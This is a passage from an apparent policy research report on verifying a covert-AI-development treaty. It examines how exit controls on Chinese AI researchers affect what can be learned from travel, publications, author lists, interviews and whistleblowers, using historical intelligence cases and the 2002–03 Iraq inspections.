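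A later New Yorker article by David Kirkpatrick relies partly on a named source, the former CIA officer Kevin Chalker. Slashdot's *America's CIA Recruited Iran's Nuclear Scientists* quotes a passage in which Chalker recalls that the Pentagon suggested killing key scientists, and that the CIA argued for trying to recruit them first because it could question them and "learn so much more". A more senior CIA official confirmed the broad outline of his account.

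These operations aimed to learn about the program and to deprive it of experts. The second aim gives even a government with nothing to hide a good reason to keep its scientists at home. It also harms scientists who never meet an intelligence officer, because their own security services may treat every foreign invitation as a possible trap.

### Disclosure without travel

Exit controls do not reliably stop disclosure. The CIA learned a lot from Adolf Tolkachev, who designed radar systems for military aircraft at an institute in Moscow. In January 1977 he approached the head of the CIA's Moscow office at a petrol station and left a note in the officer's car. The CIA ignored the note and several later approaches because it suspected a trap. The KGB, the Soviet security service, often sent false volunteers to expose American officers.

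A CIA officer first spoke to Tolkachev by telephone in March 1978 and first met him on New Year's Day 1979, almost two years after the original note. Tolkachev brought 91 pages of handwritten notes on Soviet weapons research. According to Royden, American military officials said within months that his information had saved them up to five years of research and development. He continued until the Soviet authorities arrested him in 1985. They executed him the following year. News reports said a former CIA officer, Edward Lee Howard, had betrayed him.

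Tolkachev's case shows that a state can lose secrets even when its scientists stay at home. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall had also passed secrets out of Los Alamos despite its fences and censors. But contacting the CIA in Moscow was harder for Tolkachev than walking into an embassy in Paris would have been. British intelligence checked Pasechnik's identity and got him to safety within hours, while Tolkachev waited about 14 months for a telephone call and took a serious risk with every approach. A less stubborn person would probably have given up, and Tolkachev told the CIA in 1978 that he was about to.

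He also happened to live about 400 metres from the American embassy, so he could walk past it without attracting attention, which an engineer in a closed city could not have done.

Penkovsky's case suggests that even an established source was in more danger at home than abroad. After his last trip to the West in 1961, he kept passing film to a contact in Moscow. The KGB noticed the meetings and arrested him in October 1962.

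Scientists also often travel without revealing secrets. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was the main scientific supporter of using genetic engineering for biological weapons. He was well known abroad and was president of the Federation of European Biochemical Societies from 1984 to 1986, which must have brought him into regular contact with Western biochemists. Biopreparat still remained hidden until after his death in 1988.

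Davis writes that many of the leading scientists available to Iraq's biological weapons program had studied at Western universities. The program began no later than 1974, but Western government experts did not convince their leaders that it existed until 1989 to 1991. Foreign professors could have known these scientists by name and had a good idea of their abilities, but this gave them little information about what their former students did after going home.

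These scientists had strong reasons to stay silent, including their careers, their families and perhaps their belief in the work. Their foreign colleagues also had little reason to ask about weapons over dinner. A trip gives travellers an opportunity to reveal their government's secrets, but most do not want to.

### The cases nobody knows about

All of these cases are known because somebody eventually made them public. There is no count of the scientists who travelled and said nothing of interest, or of the approaches that failed, so nobody can use these cases to calculate how likely a trip is to reveal a hidden program.

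The missing cases could bias the record in either direction. Defectors who have settled abroad can write books, but sources still at work must stay hidden. Tolkachev became known because the Soviet authorities caught him, and others like him may never have been caught. Their absence would make travel look more important than it was. But a scientist who talks to an intelligence officer at a conference and then flies home also has to keep quiet, so the record probably misses many disclosures made abroad too.

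Programs that nobody exposed are also missing from the evidence. Almost everything outsiders know about Soviet biological weapons concerns Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian part of the program. In 2006 Zilinskas wrote that the larger and more important military part remained unknown, at least in the open literature, and that nobody from the Ministry of Defence had spoken truthfully about it. Western experts had not been able to visit its sites either. The ministry may have kept its secrets by keeping its scientists at home, by choosing more loyal people or by watching them more closely. The published evidence is not enough to separate these explanations.

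### What satellites and intercepts could not supply

Satellites and intercepts gave Western governments some of the information in several of these cases. Tolkachev's first notes agreed with what American officials had from photographs and intercepted communications. He was most useful on weapons that were not yet fully operational. According to a March 1979 memorandum cited by Royden, technical collection would not supply his data on these new systems "for many years, if ever".

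The main thing foreign governments did not know about Biopreparat was its purpose. A satellite could photograph a large building, but a plant that grows bacteria for medicine can look much like one that grows them for weapons. The Soviet government had chosen civilian cover for this reason, and could claim commercial secrecy for anything it wanted to hide. Pasechnik could explain what the work was for and which parts of the program mattered most. AI poses a similar problem, since a data centre that trains a forbidden model may look from above like one that serves ordinary customers.

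Tolkachev supplied detailed knowledge without leaving Moscow, so governments can learn from people who do not travel. Travel mostly made questioning safer and allowed more time for it. Tolkachev's first meeting with the CIA was a 40-minute walk through freezing streets, and each further meeting put his life at risk. Pasechnik's questioners could return to him for years, whenever they had new questions or did not understand something in his earlier answers.

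## What can still be seen of researchers who stay at home?

A foreigner can learn a lot about an AI researcher without meeting her. Her papers give her name, employer and often email address, and free databases combine those papers into a career history. These sources are good at showing who a country's researchers are and fairly good at showing where they work, but much worse at showing what they are working on now, which is often what a verifier most needs to know.

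### Author lists

DeepSeek kept publishing after it reportedly took some employees' passports in March 2025, so it is a good example of what stays visible when travel stops. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) identified 223 people named on the five research papers that the company had released by early 2025. It matched 211 of them to profiles in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, and used software to arrange each person's past affiliations into a timeline.

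The author lists also suggest who matters most. Thirty-one people were listed on all five papers. The report on DeepSeek's V3 model sorts its 197 authors by role, with 148 in research and engineering and most of the others in data annotation or business and compliance. The paper on R1 lists 18 of its 194 contributors as core. A reader in another country could therefore identify a few dozen important people without speaking to anyone at the company.

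A Hoover Institution update of June 2026 added the papers on V3.2 and V4, which DeepSeek released in December 2025 and April 2026. The number of authors had grown to 356, and the same 31 people who had appeared on all five earlier papers also appeared on both new ones. DeepSeek went on naming its most important staff for at least another year, whatever it did with the passports.

However, author lists are an imperfect record of a lab's staff. The V3 report marks some of its authors as having left the team. Other people do important work before any paper credits them as authors. DeepSeek's first paper mentions 53 non-author contributors from its business, compliance, annotation and design teams, 40 of whom became authors of later papers. Ten of the 211 people with OpenAlex profiles had no recorded employer or university. These ten averaged fewer than five publications, and Zegart and Johnston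 think they were probably junior. People like these would be a good choice for a secret state project because few foreigners would notice that they had gone.

Automatic matching also makes mistakes. The study's list of American institutions where DeepSeek authors had supposedly worked or studied includes ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which publishes copyright licences. Both names often appear in the small print of scientific papers, so the software may have mistaken them for employers. The study also lists a children's hospital in Boston as a current affiliation.

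The OpenAlex record for the founder, Wenfeng Liang, also looks wrong. It shows him moving repeatedly between China and the United States, but he took both his degrees at Zhejiang University. According to a Jamestown Foundation profile, he published at least one paper there with Xiang Zhiyu, a machine learning specialist. OpenAlex has probably mixed his papers with those of someone else with the same name.

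Such errors matter for the study's main findings, which are that 111 of the 201 authors with known affiliations had been only at Chinese institutions and that 49 had some American experience. Mixing up two people tends to add foreign affiliations to someone who has none, so the true share who never left China may be higher than 55%. A verifier who used the same data to check a list of employees would need to correct the data by hand, preferably with help from people who know the researchers.

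### The Carnegie count

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, covers far more people. It starts with the 5,823 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2025. These papers had 25,677 authors. The career data came from OpenReview, the website where authors submit their papers and describe their own careers (Stan, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, 2026). Ma and Yang processed the data with AI tools and had people check the results.

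The count covered only the 10,280 authors whose education and career could be traced from their first degree onwards. Of these, 4,174 worked in China and 3,514 in the United States, according to *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상* in the South Korean newspaper 세계일보. China's share was 41%, up from 27% in 2022, while the American share fell from 46% to 34%. Among researchers with a first degree from China, 69% now worked there, up from 57% three years earlier.

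These figures don't measure the effect of the exit controls, because the researchers had submitted their papers by 2025, before the approval requirement became public. Carnegie attributes the higher share who stay to the many jobs in China's AI industry and to tighter American visa rules. Officials' advice against visiting the United States might have raised the share slightly, but the study can't separate that effect from the others.

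The sample also leaves out 60% of the authors. Some may not have bothered to fill in their profiles, but people whose employers prefer discretion are also likely to leave theirs incomplete. The 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample, so part of the change since then could come from differences in who completes a profile, for example if Chinese students do so more often than engineers at American companies. This alone is unlikely to explain a change as large as China's.

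Other counts of the field give different numbers. *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports an analysis by The Economist in which 51% of NeurIPS 2025 authors had started out in China, whereas Carnegie's figure for first degrees is 57%. The article also cites the research-data company Digital Science, which counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States.

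A total of 51,000 is too large for verification, because the tracking Scher and Thiergart proposed would cover a few thousand experts at most. Most published authors presumably could not lead the training of a frontier model, and some people capable of it have not published in years. An outsider can find the names easily enough but then has to decide which to watch.

NeurIPS is also a better guide to universities than to companies. In 2022 three of the ten institutions with the most authors were companies, but by 2025 only Google remained, in seventh place, and Peking University and Tsinghua University held the top two. *The Economist* warns in *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) that the conference may not be representative of the field. Chinese academics often need papers at leading conferences to be promoted, while the best American researchers increasingly work in secretive company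 laboratories. Conference papers may therefore reveal less about American company researchers who can travel freely than about Chinese academics who need permission to go abroad.

### Where they work

The affiliation listed on a paper usually places a researcher in a city. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) mapped the institutions on every paper accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and found that three hubs, Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco, increasingly shape the research. An affiliation may be all a verifier needs at first to locate a professor, but if a researcher works for a large company with offices in several cities, it could leave many possible buildings.

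Outsiders learn more when a researcher moves. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, show that outsiders can follow named people over several years. They took 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019, and checked where they were in 2025. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere.

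The result suggests that a small team could keep track of a few hundred people. But these researchers had ordinary careers, and most had no reason to hide a move. A check every six years would also be too slow for a treaty, because a covert program could start and finish between checks.

Other public sources can supply some of the missing information. A personal web page may name a doctoral supervisor, who can often say where a former student went. College Towns' *where did the deepseek team study* used short online biographies to trace several DeepSeek researchers to three supervisors at Peking University. Career sites give job titles and starting dates. Job advertisements show that an employer is building a team in a particular city, though they don't name current staff. For example, all the posts Manus advertised after its founders' release were in Beijing.

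Patents can also help, because they name inventors and usually the company that owns the invention. They tend to appear long after the work, because patent offices normally publish applications about 18 months after filing. A government can also keep a patent secret. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his patent on nuclear chain reactions secret.

Affiliation data on DeepSeek's staff has become less complete as the company has grown. Zegart and Johnston had affiliations for 201 of 223 authors, or 90%. The update had them for 271 of 356, or 76%. The update's stricter rules for including data might explain some of the drop, but new employees with few publications would also lower the share. If new employees are part of the cause, researchers' locations become harder to track at the very companies that hire many young people.

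The Carnegie figures also suggest that outsiders have few foreign colleagues in China to ask. Only 118 of the 4,174 researchers who worked there had taken their first degree elsewhere, and some of those 118 may be Chinese citizens who studied abroad. Another 1,847 researchers with Chinese first degrees worked outside the country, and many of them probably still talk to former classmates in China. Exit controls on people in China do not prevent these conversations, although contact restrictions could.

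### What they are working on

The published talent studies are hardly designed to establish what a person is doing now. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, whose approach Carnegie later adopted, lists three questions about leading researchers: where they come from, where they work, and what career paths they have taken. It omits their current projects with good reason, since a paper describes finished work.

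DeepSeek's V4 paper, published in April 2026, names people who had helped to build the model by then. It does not show what any of them did afterwards, such as whether they spent May working on the model's successor or on a military contract. Its role labels are too broad to show what kind of work each person did, since "Research and engineering" covers both someone who designs a training method and someone who repairs the software that runs it.

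A researcher's past specialism is also a weak guide. Training a permitted model takes almost the same skills as training a forbidden one, so a verifier can rarely conclude much when an expert in training methods joins an institute that trains models. The verifier would learn more if a specialist in making large clusters of chips work together moved to an organisation that had declared no large cluster.

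Companies also control what they publish. A job advertisement for engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips running for months would reveal a lot about an employer's plans, so a careful employer would write a vaguer one. DeepSeek's openness about its models is a commercial choice that it could change without breaking any rule.

One person who attends a conference can bring news of a dozen who stayed at home, because informal talk there can reveal what colleagues are doing as well as unpublished work. A student who has permission to travel may mention that her supervisor has stopped taking students, or that half the laboratory has gone to a new institute whose name she doesn't know. She may not realise that this interests anyone.

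A travel restriction list that covers only the most senior researchers omits students and junior colleagues who know some of the same things. Foreigners therefore learn much less when the whole group stays at home than when only its senior members do. Video calls can replace a conference talk but not the informal conversations around it, and speakers in China have to assume that someone may be recording them.

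### Who travels to conferences

The studies described above count authors, not travellers. If a paper has eight Chinese authors, one of them may attend the conference, or only a co-author who lives in California, or nobody. China could therefore have a record number of papers at NeurIPS while very few people from China attended. Estimating the effect of exit controls would require the number of people who came from China to each conference, preferably divided into students, academics and company staff.

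Even a clear fall in that number could have several causes. The United States may refuse a visa or take too long to decide. The fare and the hotel may cost more than a student's grant covers. An institution may stop paying for a particular conference in protest at something its organisers or their government did. An organiser who knows only that a researcher is absent cannot distinguish any of these causes from an official in China refusing permission.

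Comparing attendance across venues would help to separate these causes. NeurIPS met in San Diego in December 2025 and had a second site in Mexico City, partly because some participants had struggled to get American visas. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, met in April 2025 in Singapore, which lets Chinese citizens visit without a visa. If researchers from China avoided San Diego but went to the other two, American visas or Beijing's advice about the United States would be the likely reason. A general approval requirement should reduce travel to all three.

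Which researchers stay away is also evidence of the cause. High costs and visa refusals affect students heavily, while the reported approval lists cover people whose work the state considers important. A boycott should reduce attendance at one conference but not at others that year. The third large conference, ICML, met in Seoul in July 2026, about six weeks after Bloomberg reported the approval requirement. If Chinese students came to Seoul as usual but senior engineers from Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, exit controls would be a better explanation than cost. This would still not be proof, because the same pattern would appear if the companies had told their engineers to stay at home and work.

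### Flerov and the silent journals

Analysts sometimes learn more from a researcher's absence than from anything she publishes. The best-known example involves Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who in 1940 had discovered, with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium atoms can split without any outside trigger. In 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Soviet armed forces. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he looked through recent foreign scientific journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too.

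He was right about the bomb, but the popular story is too simple. The silence of the journals was at most one of several reasons the Soviet government ordered new research on uranium in September 1942. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes the letter without mentioning journals, and says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. According to the Wilson Center, an American research institute, Stalin acted after prodding from his own scientists and after intelligence reports about the secret British and American project.

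The silence was also public knowledge. During the war, TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced voluntary censorship of all scientific publications, that some nuclear research at the University of California was now secret, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. An ordinary reader could have concluded that physicists had gone into some kind of war work. Flerov could draw a narrower conclusion because he knew that his own subject had been one of the busiest in physics, and that papers on such a subject do not normally stop appearing within two years.

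A missing reply is weaker evidence. Flerov and Petrzhak's 1940 discovery reportedly drew no response from American physicists, which some accounts treat as another sign of the secret project. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books suggests on its blog that the reason may be simpler, since the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Nazi Germany in 1939 and Americans had little wish to correspond with Soviet scientists.

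### The German lecture lists

Rudolf Peierls and Klaus Fuchs, two physicists who had fled Germany and were working on the British bomb project, are said to have checked the lists of physics lectures that German universities published each term to see whether leading physicists were still in their usual posts. Most seemed to be teaching their usual courses, which suggested that Germany had not gathered its physicists for a crash program, as the Americans later did at Los Alamos. The story usually rests on Peierls's own later account, so its details are uncertain.

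The conclusion was broadly correct, but the lecture lists were good evidence only against a huge effort. Heisenberg held university posts while he worked on Germany's nuclear program, and a small project can use part of a professor's week without changing the lecture list at all. Chinese course catalogues would have the same limit today. A verifier might learn from them that forty professors had stopped teaching, but not that forty professors had each begun to spend Fridays on something else.

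### How much an absence proves

How much an analyst should learn from an absence depends on how common such absences are when nothing is being hidden. The following calculation shows this with made-up numbers, which are not estimates for China or any other country.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a covert program. She then notices that many of its leading researchers have stopped travelling. If there is a program, she thinks the chance of seeing this is 80%, since the state would want to keep those people at home. If there is no program and no general limit on travel, she thinks the chance is only 5%.

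Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these numbers. The chance of both a program and the absences is 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08. The chance of the absences without a program is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The probability of a program given the absences is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%, up from 10%.

Now suppose the country restricts travel for its whole AI industry. The probability that leading researchers stop travelling is then 0.95 if there is a program and 0.85 if there is none. The same calculation gives 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.765), so the same observation raises the analyst's estimate of the probability of a program from 10% to only 11%.

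| Situation | Chance of a program at first | If leading researchers stop travelling | If they keep travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general controls | 10% | 64% | 2% |
| Blanket controls | 10% | 11% | 4% |

If there is a program, its researchers probably stay at home with or without blanket controls. The controls mainly raise the probability that researchers stay at home when there is no program, from 0.05 to 0.85, so that absence becomes normal. A state that wanted to hide a few hundred people could therefore restrict several thousand, most of whom have nothing to hide.

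The last column shows how controls disadvantage a state that is complying. Without controls, its researchers would go on travelling 95% of the time, and each time the analyst's suspicion would fall to about 2%. Under blanket controls, the state would have this chance to reassure others only 15% of the time. A government that restricts travel to protect its companies therefore gives up an easy way to show it has no covert program.

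Selective controls can reveal whom the state considers most important, because foreigners can partly reconstruct the list of restricted researchers by sending invitations and seeing who declines. Suppose that researchers who are free to travel decline one invitation in three. If each decision were independent, about four in 1,000 would decline five in a row. If 60 did, most of them would probably have a reason in common, which an intelligence service would want to identify. In reality the decisions are not independent, because a new baby or a large project could lead someone to decline all five.

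China's reported controls fall between these two cases. Officials choose people individually, but they do so across a whole industry, which already makes absence fairly normal. An analyst who applied the first calculation to China would be far too suspicious, because she would be ignoring a known and innocent reason why a famous engineer did not come to Seoul.

### When the papers stop

Exit controls do not by themselves stop anyone from publishing, so a researcher's silence in the literature can still be useful evidence when her absence from conferences no longer is. Suppose the analyst in the second case also notices that many of the same researchers have stopped publishing, while their colleagues publish as before. If she puts the probability of this at 0.6 with a program and 0.1 without one, her estimate of the chance of a program rises from 11% to 43%. This assumes that the travel limits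 do not themselves make people publish less, whether or not there is a program.

A state could respond by limiting publication for everyone. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 in place of 0.6 and 0.1, the chance of a program would be only 12%. But this would do much more harm than limiting travel, because academics need papers for promotion and companies such as DeepSeek attract users and staff by publishing. China's draft export rules would not restrict publication this broadly.

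A state could hide researchers' move into a covert program by keeping their names in print. The researchers could publish old results slowly, or colleagues could add their names to papers on harmless topics. A database that only counts publications would not reveal the change. A specialist might notice that a brilliant experimenter had produced nothing but surveys for two years, though this also happens in many honest careers.

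Ordinary company secrecy is a bigger problem. When a researcher leaves a university for a private laboratory that publishes little, her papers stop for reasons unrelated to any government. This is already common in the United States, so an analyst who treated every missing American author as a sign of a covert program would raise hundreds of false alarms.

A researcher's absence from new papers is most informative when that person has been publishing regularly. DeepSeek's 31 regular authors, for example, all appeared on all seven papers over more than two years. If the company's next paper listed 30 of them, the obvious explanation would be a job change. If it listed 19, and the other 12 did not turn up at a competitor, a university or a new start-up within a few months, foreign analysts would have good reason to ask about them.

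## How do exit controls affect interviews and whistleblowing?

An employee who knows of a violation needs a safe way to reach the verifier, a private place to talk, protection from reprisals, a refuge if things go badly, and safety for her relatives. Exit controls mainly take away the refuge, and they can leave her relatives at risk. They interfere less with the conversation, because a verifier can meet her in her own country if the government allows it.

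### What each control takes away

Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a building secured by the verifier. The building could be an office near the employees' own, so the visits would not require anyone to cross a border. All visits would be the same length, so that a long conversation would not give a whistleblower away. Some companies in the AI supply chain are too large for every employee to visit. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, for example, each have around 100,000 employees.

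An employee could check what her employer has told the verifier while inside the building. The employer would load its declarations onto a personal computer for her to read. A representative of each side would be in the room but unable to see the screen, so the verifier would not see the company's secrets and the company would not see which line made her hesitate. She could then say whether the declarations match what she knows.

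Passport custody or an exit ban would not stop a researcher from visiting this office. A duty to report foreign contacts could do more damage, although it leaves her free to travel. If officials question her after every meeting with foreigners, they don't need to bug the room, because she has to tell them what she said or lie. If she lies badly, she may decide not to say anything she would have to hide.

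If researchers need approval to travel abroad, officials can quietly punish one who gives an interview or reports wrongdoing. They can refuse her next three conference trips without accusing her of anything. A treaty might forbid reprisals against witnesses, but she would struggle to prove that the refusals were a reprisal, because officials refuse trips for many other reasons.

A whistleblower may also need to leave the country for good. Baker and colleagues suggest offering whistleblowers asylum or refugee status, along with financial rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their tips help bring in, and reported awarding $600 million in 2023. A reward like this is worth little to a whistleblower who can't leave the country she informed on.

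Vladimir Pasechnik could ask for asylum in 1989 because he was already in Paris. A foreign embassy at home is a poor substitute for being abroad. The astrophysicist Fang Lizhi and his wife took refuge in the American embassy in Beijing in June 1989, and the Chinese government did not let them leave the country for a year.

The table below compares the controls on the assumption that a researcher may still legally meet the verifier at home.

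| Control | Channel and privacy | Protection from reprisal | Somewhere to go | Relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice against travel | Fewer meetings abroad | Little changed | Available | Little changed |
| Reporting duty with debriefing | She must disclose each meeting or lie | Weaker, since officials know whom she met | Available | Little changed |
| Passport custody | Meetings abroad only on approved trips | Little changed | Only on approved trips | Little changed |
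| Approval requirement | Meetings abroad only on approved trips | Officials can refuse later trips without a reason | Only on approved trips | Exposed if they need approval too |
| Exit ban | No meetings abroad | The ban may itself be the reprisal | Only an embassy | Free to leave, but she cannot follow |
| Seclusion | None, unless the verifier can enter the site | Very weak | None | Often confined with her |

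### Relatives as leverage

A government can deter a witness by restricting her family's travel, even if she can travel freely herself. Under the rule for relatives that Bloomberg reported in September 2026, a Chinese founder might fly to Singapore while her husband and children stay in Hangzhou. She could talk to a verifier in private, and the Singaporean police could protect her from abduction. But she would know, without officials having to threaten anyone, that if she accepted asylum she might not see her children for years.

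A witness who plans to go home has the same concern. She may trust the verifier to protect her name but still worry that, if it leaks, her husband could lose his job or her son his university place. An engineer without a spouse or children has less to lose, so a state that wanted a loyal team for a secret project might prefer people with families.

The state has less leverage over a researcher whose close relatives already live abroad, such as a daughter studying in London. Requiring families to get approval to travel lets officials stop more relatives from leaving, but it doesn't bring back those who have left. A verifier would also find it hard to remove the leverage completely. An agreement can let a witness bring her spouse and children, but she will probably have parents, siblings and cousins still in the country.

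### Iraq, 2002–2003

In 2002 the United Nations tried to give scientists in Iraq's dictatorship most of what a witness needs. On 8 November the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last chance to show that it had given up its weapons of mass destruction. The resolution, reprinted in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), let inspectors interview anyone they wished, wherever they chose, with no Iraqi officials present, and take interviewees and their families out of the country. It also required Iraq to name everyone who had ever worked on its chemical, biological, nuclear and ballistic missile programs.

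The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear inspections. A new UN commission, UNMOVIC, handled the rest under Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat.

The resolution made binding the practical arrangements that Blix and the head of the IAEA had set out in an earlier letter. Under these arrangements, Iraqi escorts would help the inspectors communicate with the people they wanted to interview, so the government would usually know whom the inspectors had invited.

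By 28 January 2003, UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews but had not held any, according to the IAEA (2003). In late January, one man came to the agreed hotel with an Iraqi official and refused to talk without a witness.

The first private interview took place on 6 February, the day after the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented his case against Iraq to the Security Council. It lasted three and a half hours. General Amer al-Saadi, Saddam Hussein's science adviser, said the scientist had agreed because of growing international pressure on Baghdad, the American broadcaster VOA reported. Such pressure more plausibly explains a government decision to let him talk than a private change of mind.

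The later numbers also suggest that the government's position mattered more than the courage of individual scientists. In January Iraq had promised to "encourage" people to accept interviews. UNMOVIC held three without a tape recorder on 6 and 7 February, and Reuters reported on 18 February that no more had taken place. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) says that none of the 28 people it had asked by the end of February agreed at first, though three later did. Then, as an invasion became more likely, seven people accepted in one week.

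| Date in 2003 | People asked for a private interview | Accepted or interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 16 | 0 |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| 18 March, when inspectors left | 54 | 14 |

According to the final figures in the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, about a quarter of the people UNMOVIC asked for a private interview gave one, and all of these interviews took place inside Iraq.

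Many of the others would talk only with an official in the room or a tape recorder running. The inspectors rejected taping because they thought it inhibited people. But Blix later explained that witnesses often wanted the official there to prove they had revealed nothing they shouldn't have, which they couldn't do after a private interview. The routine visits that Baker and colleagues propose would reduce the problem because they would not single anyone out, but a suspicious government could still ask each visitor to account for the time.

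### Why nobody was interviewed abroad

The United States wanted UNMOVIC to use its power to take people abroad much more. According to Nadis, in *Spiriting away scientists*, the Bush administration asked the inspectors to court defectors aggressively, and some American officials favoured removing unwilling weapons experts by force. Blix refused, saying "We are not going to abduct anybody" and that his commission was not "a defection agency".

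Interviewing the scientists abroad also posed practical problems. Time's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reports that Cyprus agreed to host the interviews but would not grant asylum to the scientists or their families. Britain and the United States had offered to take them. A scientist, watched by his government throughout, therefore had to agree to leave Iraq for Cyprus in the hope of settling in Britain or the United States.

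On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that UNMOVIC would shortly request interviews abroad, because it was difficult to rule out undue influence inside Iraq. The IAEA had also settled its terms for such interviews. But the inspectors withdrew on 18 March, before anyone had left Iraq for an interview, and the war began the next day.

Blix doubted that interviews abroad would have revealed much. The Americans had told him that a scientist could bring a family of ten, but he thought some relative would always be left behind for the regime to take revenge on. In his last briefing to the Security Council that June, he said that the regime had "cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews" (Blix, 2003, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*). The inspectors had also run out of time. Iraq had named many people who it said had helped destroy its biological and chemical weapons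 in 1991, but UNMOVIC interviewed only a handful of them.

Shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, called the restrictions on interviews the most incriminating evidence that Saddam Hussein was hiding something. After the invasion, American searchers found no stockpiles of the suspected weapons, and most of the scientists who had refused private interviews had probably had little to reveal. Straw's conclusion was natural, but he was wrong to treat the refusals as something that would be unusual if Iraq had no weapons, because a frightened scientist will refuse to meet an inspector alone in either case.

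Iraq is an extreme case because the inspectors had less than four months, an invasion was approaching, and the scientists lived under a notoriously violent regime. A state that had joined an AI agreement voluntarily might allow years of routine visits. Still, the Iraqi scientists had a legal route out of the country for themselves and their families and none used it, so lifting exit controls on paper would not be enough to make witnesses talk.

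Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, citing strong precedent. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, which fits the evidence from Iraq better. Interviews in a neutral country would address undue influence at home. But a witness who does not trust her government's permission to travel may refuse them, just as she might have refused an interview in Baghdad.

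### Who would know about a violation

Exit controls would restrict some potential witnesses more than others. Baker and colleagues list the kinds of employee who would know about different violations. If a company lied about how it was using a declared data centre, the potential witnesses would include the researchers who did the work, the officials who ordered it and the engineers who deceived the monitoring equipment. China's reported approval lists, which are based on the importance of people's work, would probably cover many of them.

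Many more kinds of people would know about an undeclared data centre, including builders, security guards, maintenance staff, chip and power suppliers, accountants and lawyers. Few of them are likely to be on a list of top AI talent. An electrician on holiday in Thailand could report that a warehouse uses as much power as a small town, although she could not say what the computers inside were training.

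Deceiving the monitoring equipment might require much rarer skills. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Another estimated that Europe has 200 or more. The RAND paper suggests that a verifier could identify most of the leading ones and give each a chance to report a violation. But a government could identify its own specialists just as easily and stop them from traveling abroad.

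### The chance that somebody talks

The chance of a leak from a secret project depends on how many people know about it. Suppose *n* people know about a violation, and each independently has a probability *p* of disclosing it in a given year. The probability that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one disclosure that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For *n*, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three leading models. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) had 287 contributors, 85 of them "core". Meta's Llama 3 (2024) had 529, with 222 core, and Google DeepMind's Gemini had 1,254, with 712 core. The companies defined these categories differently, and the GPT-4 list leaves out staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computers. The lists probably also omit many people who could report something, such as those who built the data centres.

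These are old models now, but DeepSeek's author lists are similar in size. The R1 paper listed 194 people in 2025, 18 of them core authors, and DeepSeek's main papers had listed 356 people in total by April 2026.

Nobody has measured *p* for AI staff. The values of 0.5% and 0.1% in the table are illustrative, and the last column uses a published estimate for other kinds of secret.

| People who know | A group of about that size | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.0004% |
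|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Core contributors to R1 | 9% | 2% | 0.007% |
| 85 | Core contributors to GPT-4 | 35% | 8% | 0.03% |
| 300 | All contributors to GPT-4 | 78% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 1,254 | All contributors to Gemini | 99.8% | 71% | 0.5% |

The results depend heavily on *p*, the chance that a given staff member discloses the program in a given year, which nobody knows. With 300 staff, a verifier could expect a disclosure within a year or two if *p* is 0.5%, but would probably wait several years if it is 0.1%. At 0.1%, the chance of at least one disclosure is 26% in the first year and 78% over five years. That wait may be too long for AI, since a covert program could have trained several models by then.

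The figure of 0.0004%, or about four in a million per person per year, comes from the physicist David Grimes. In 2016 he estimated it from conspiracies that had come to light, including the American surveillance program that Edward Snowden exposed. At this rate, a secret shared by 300 people would be very unlikely to leak.

Grimes's figure is probably too low for a small team whose members know what they are working on. He used high estimates of how many people were involved, which lowers the rate per person. In the surveillance case, he counted roughly the whole staff of the agency, many of whom knew nothing about the program. But he also studied only conspiracies that failed, which raises the rate.

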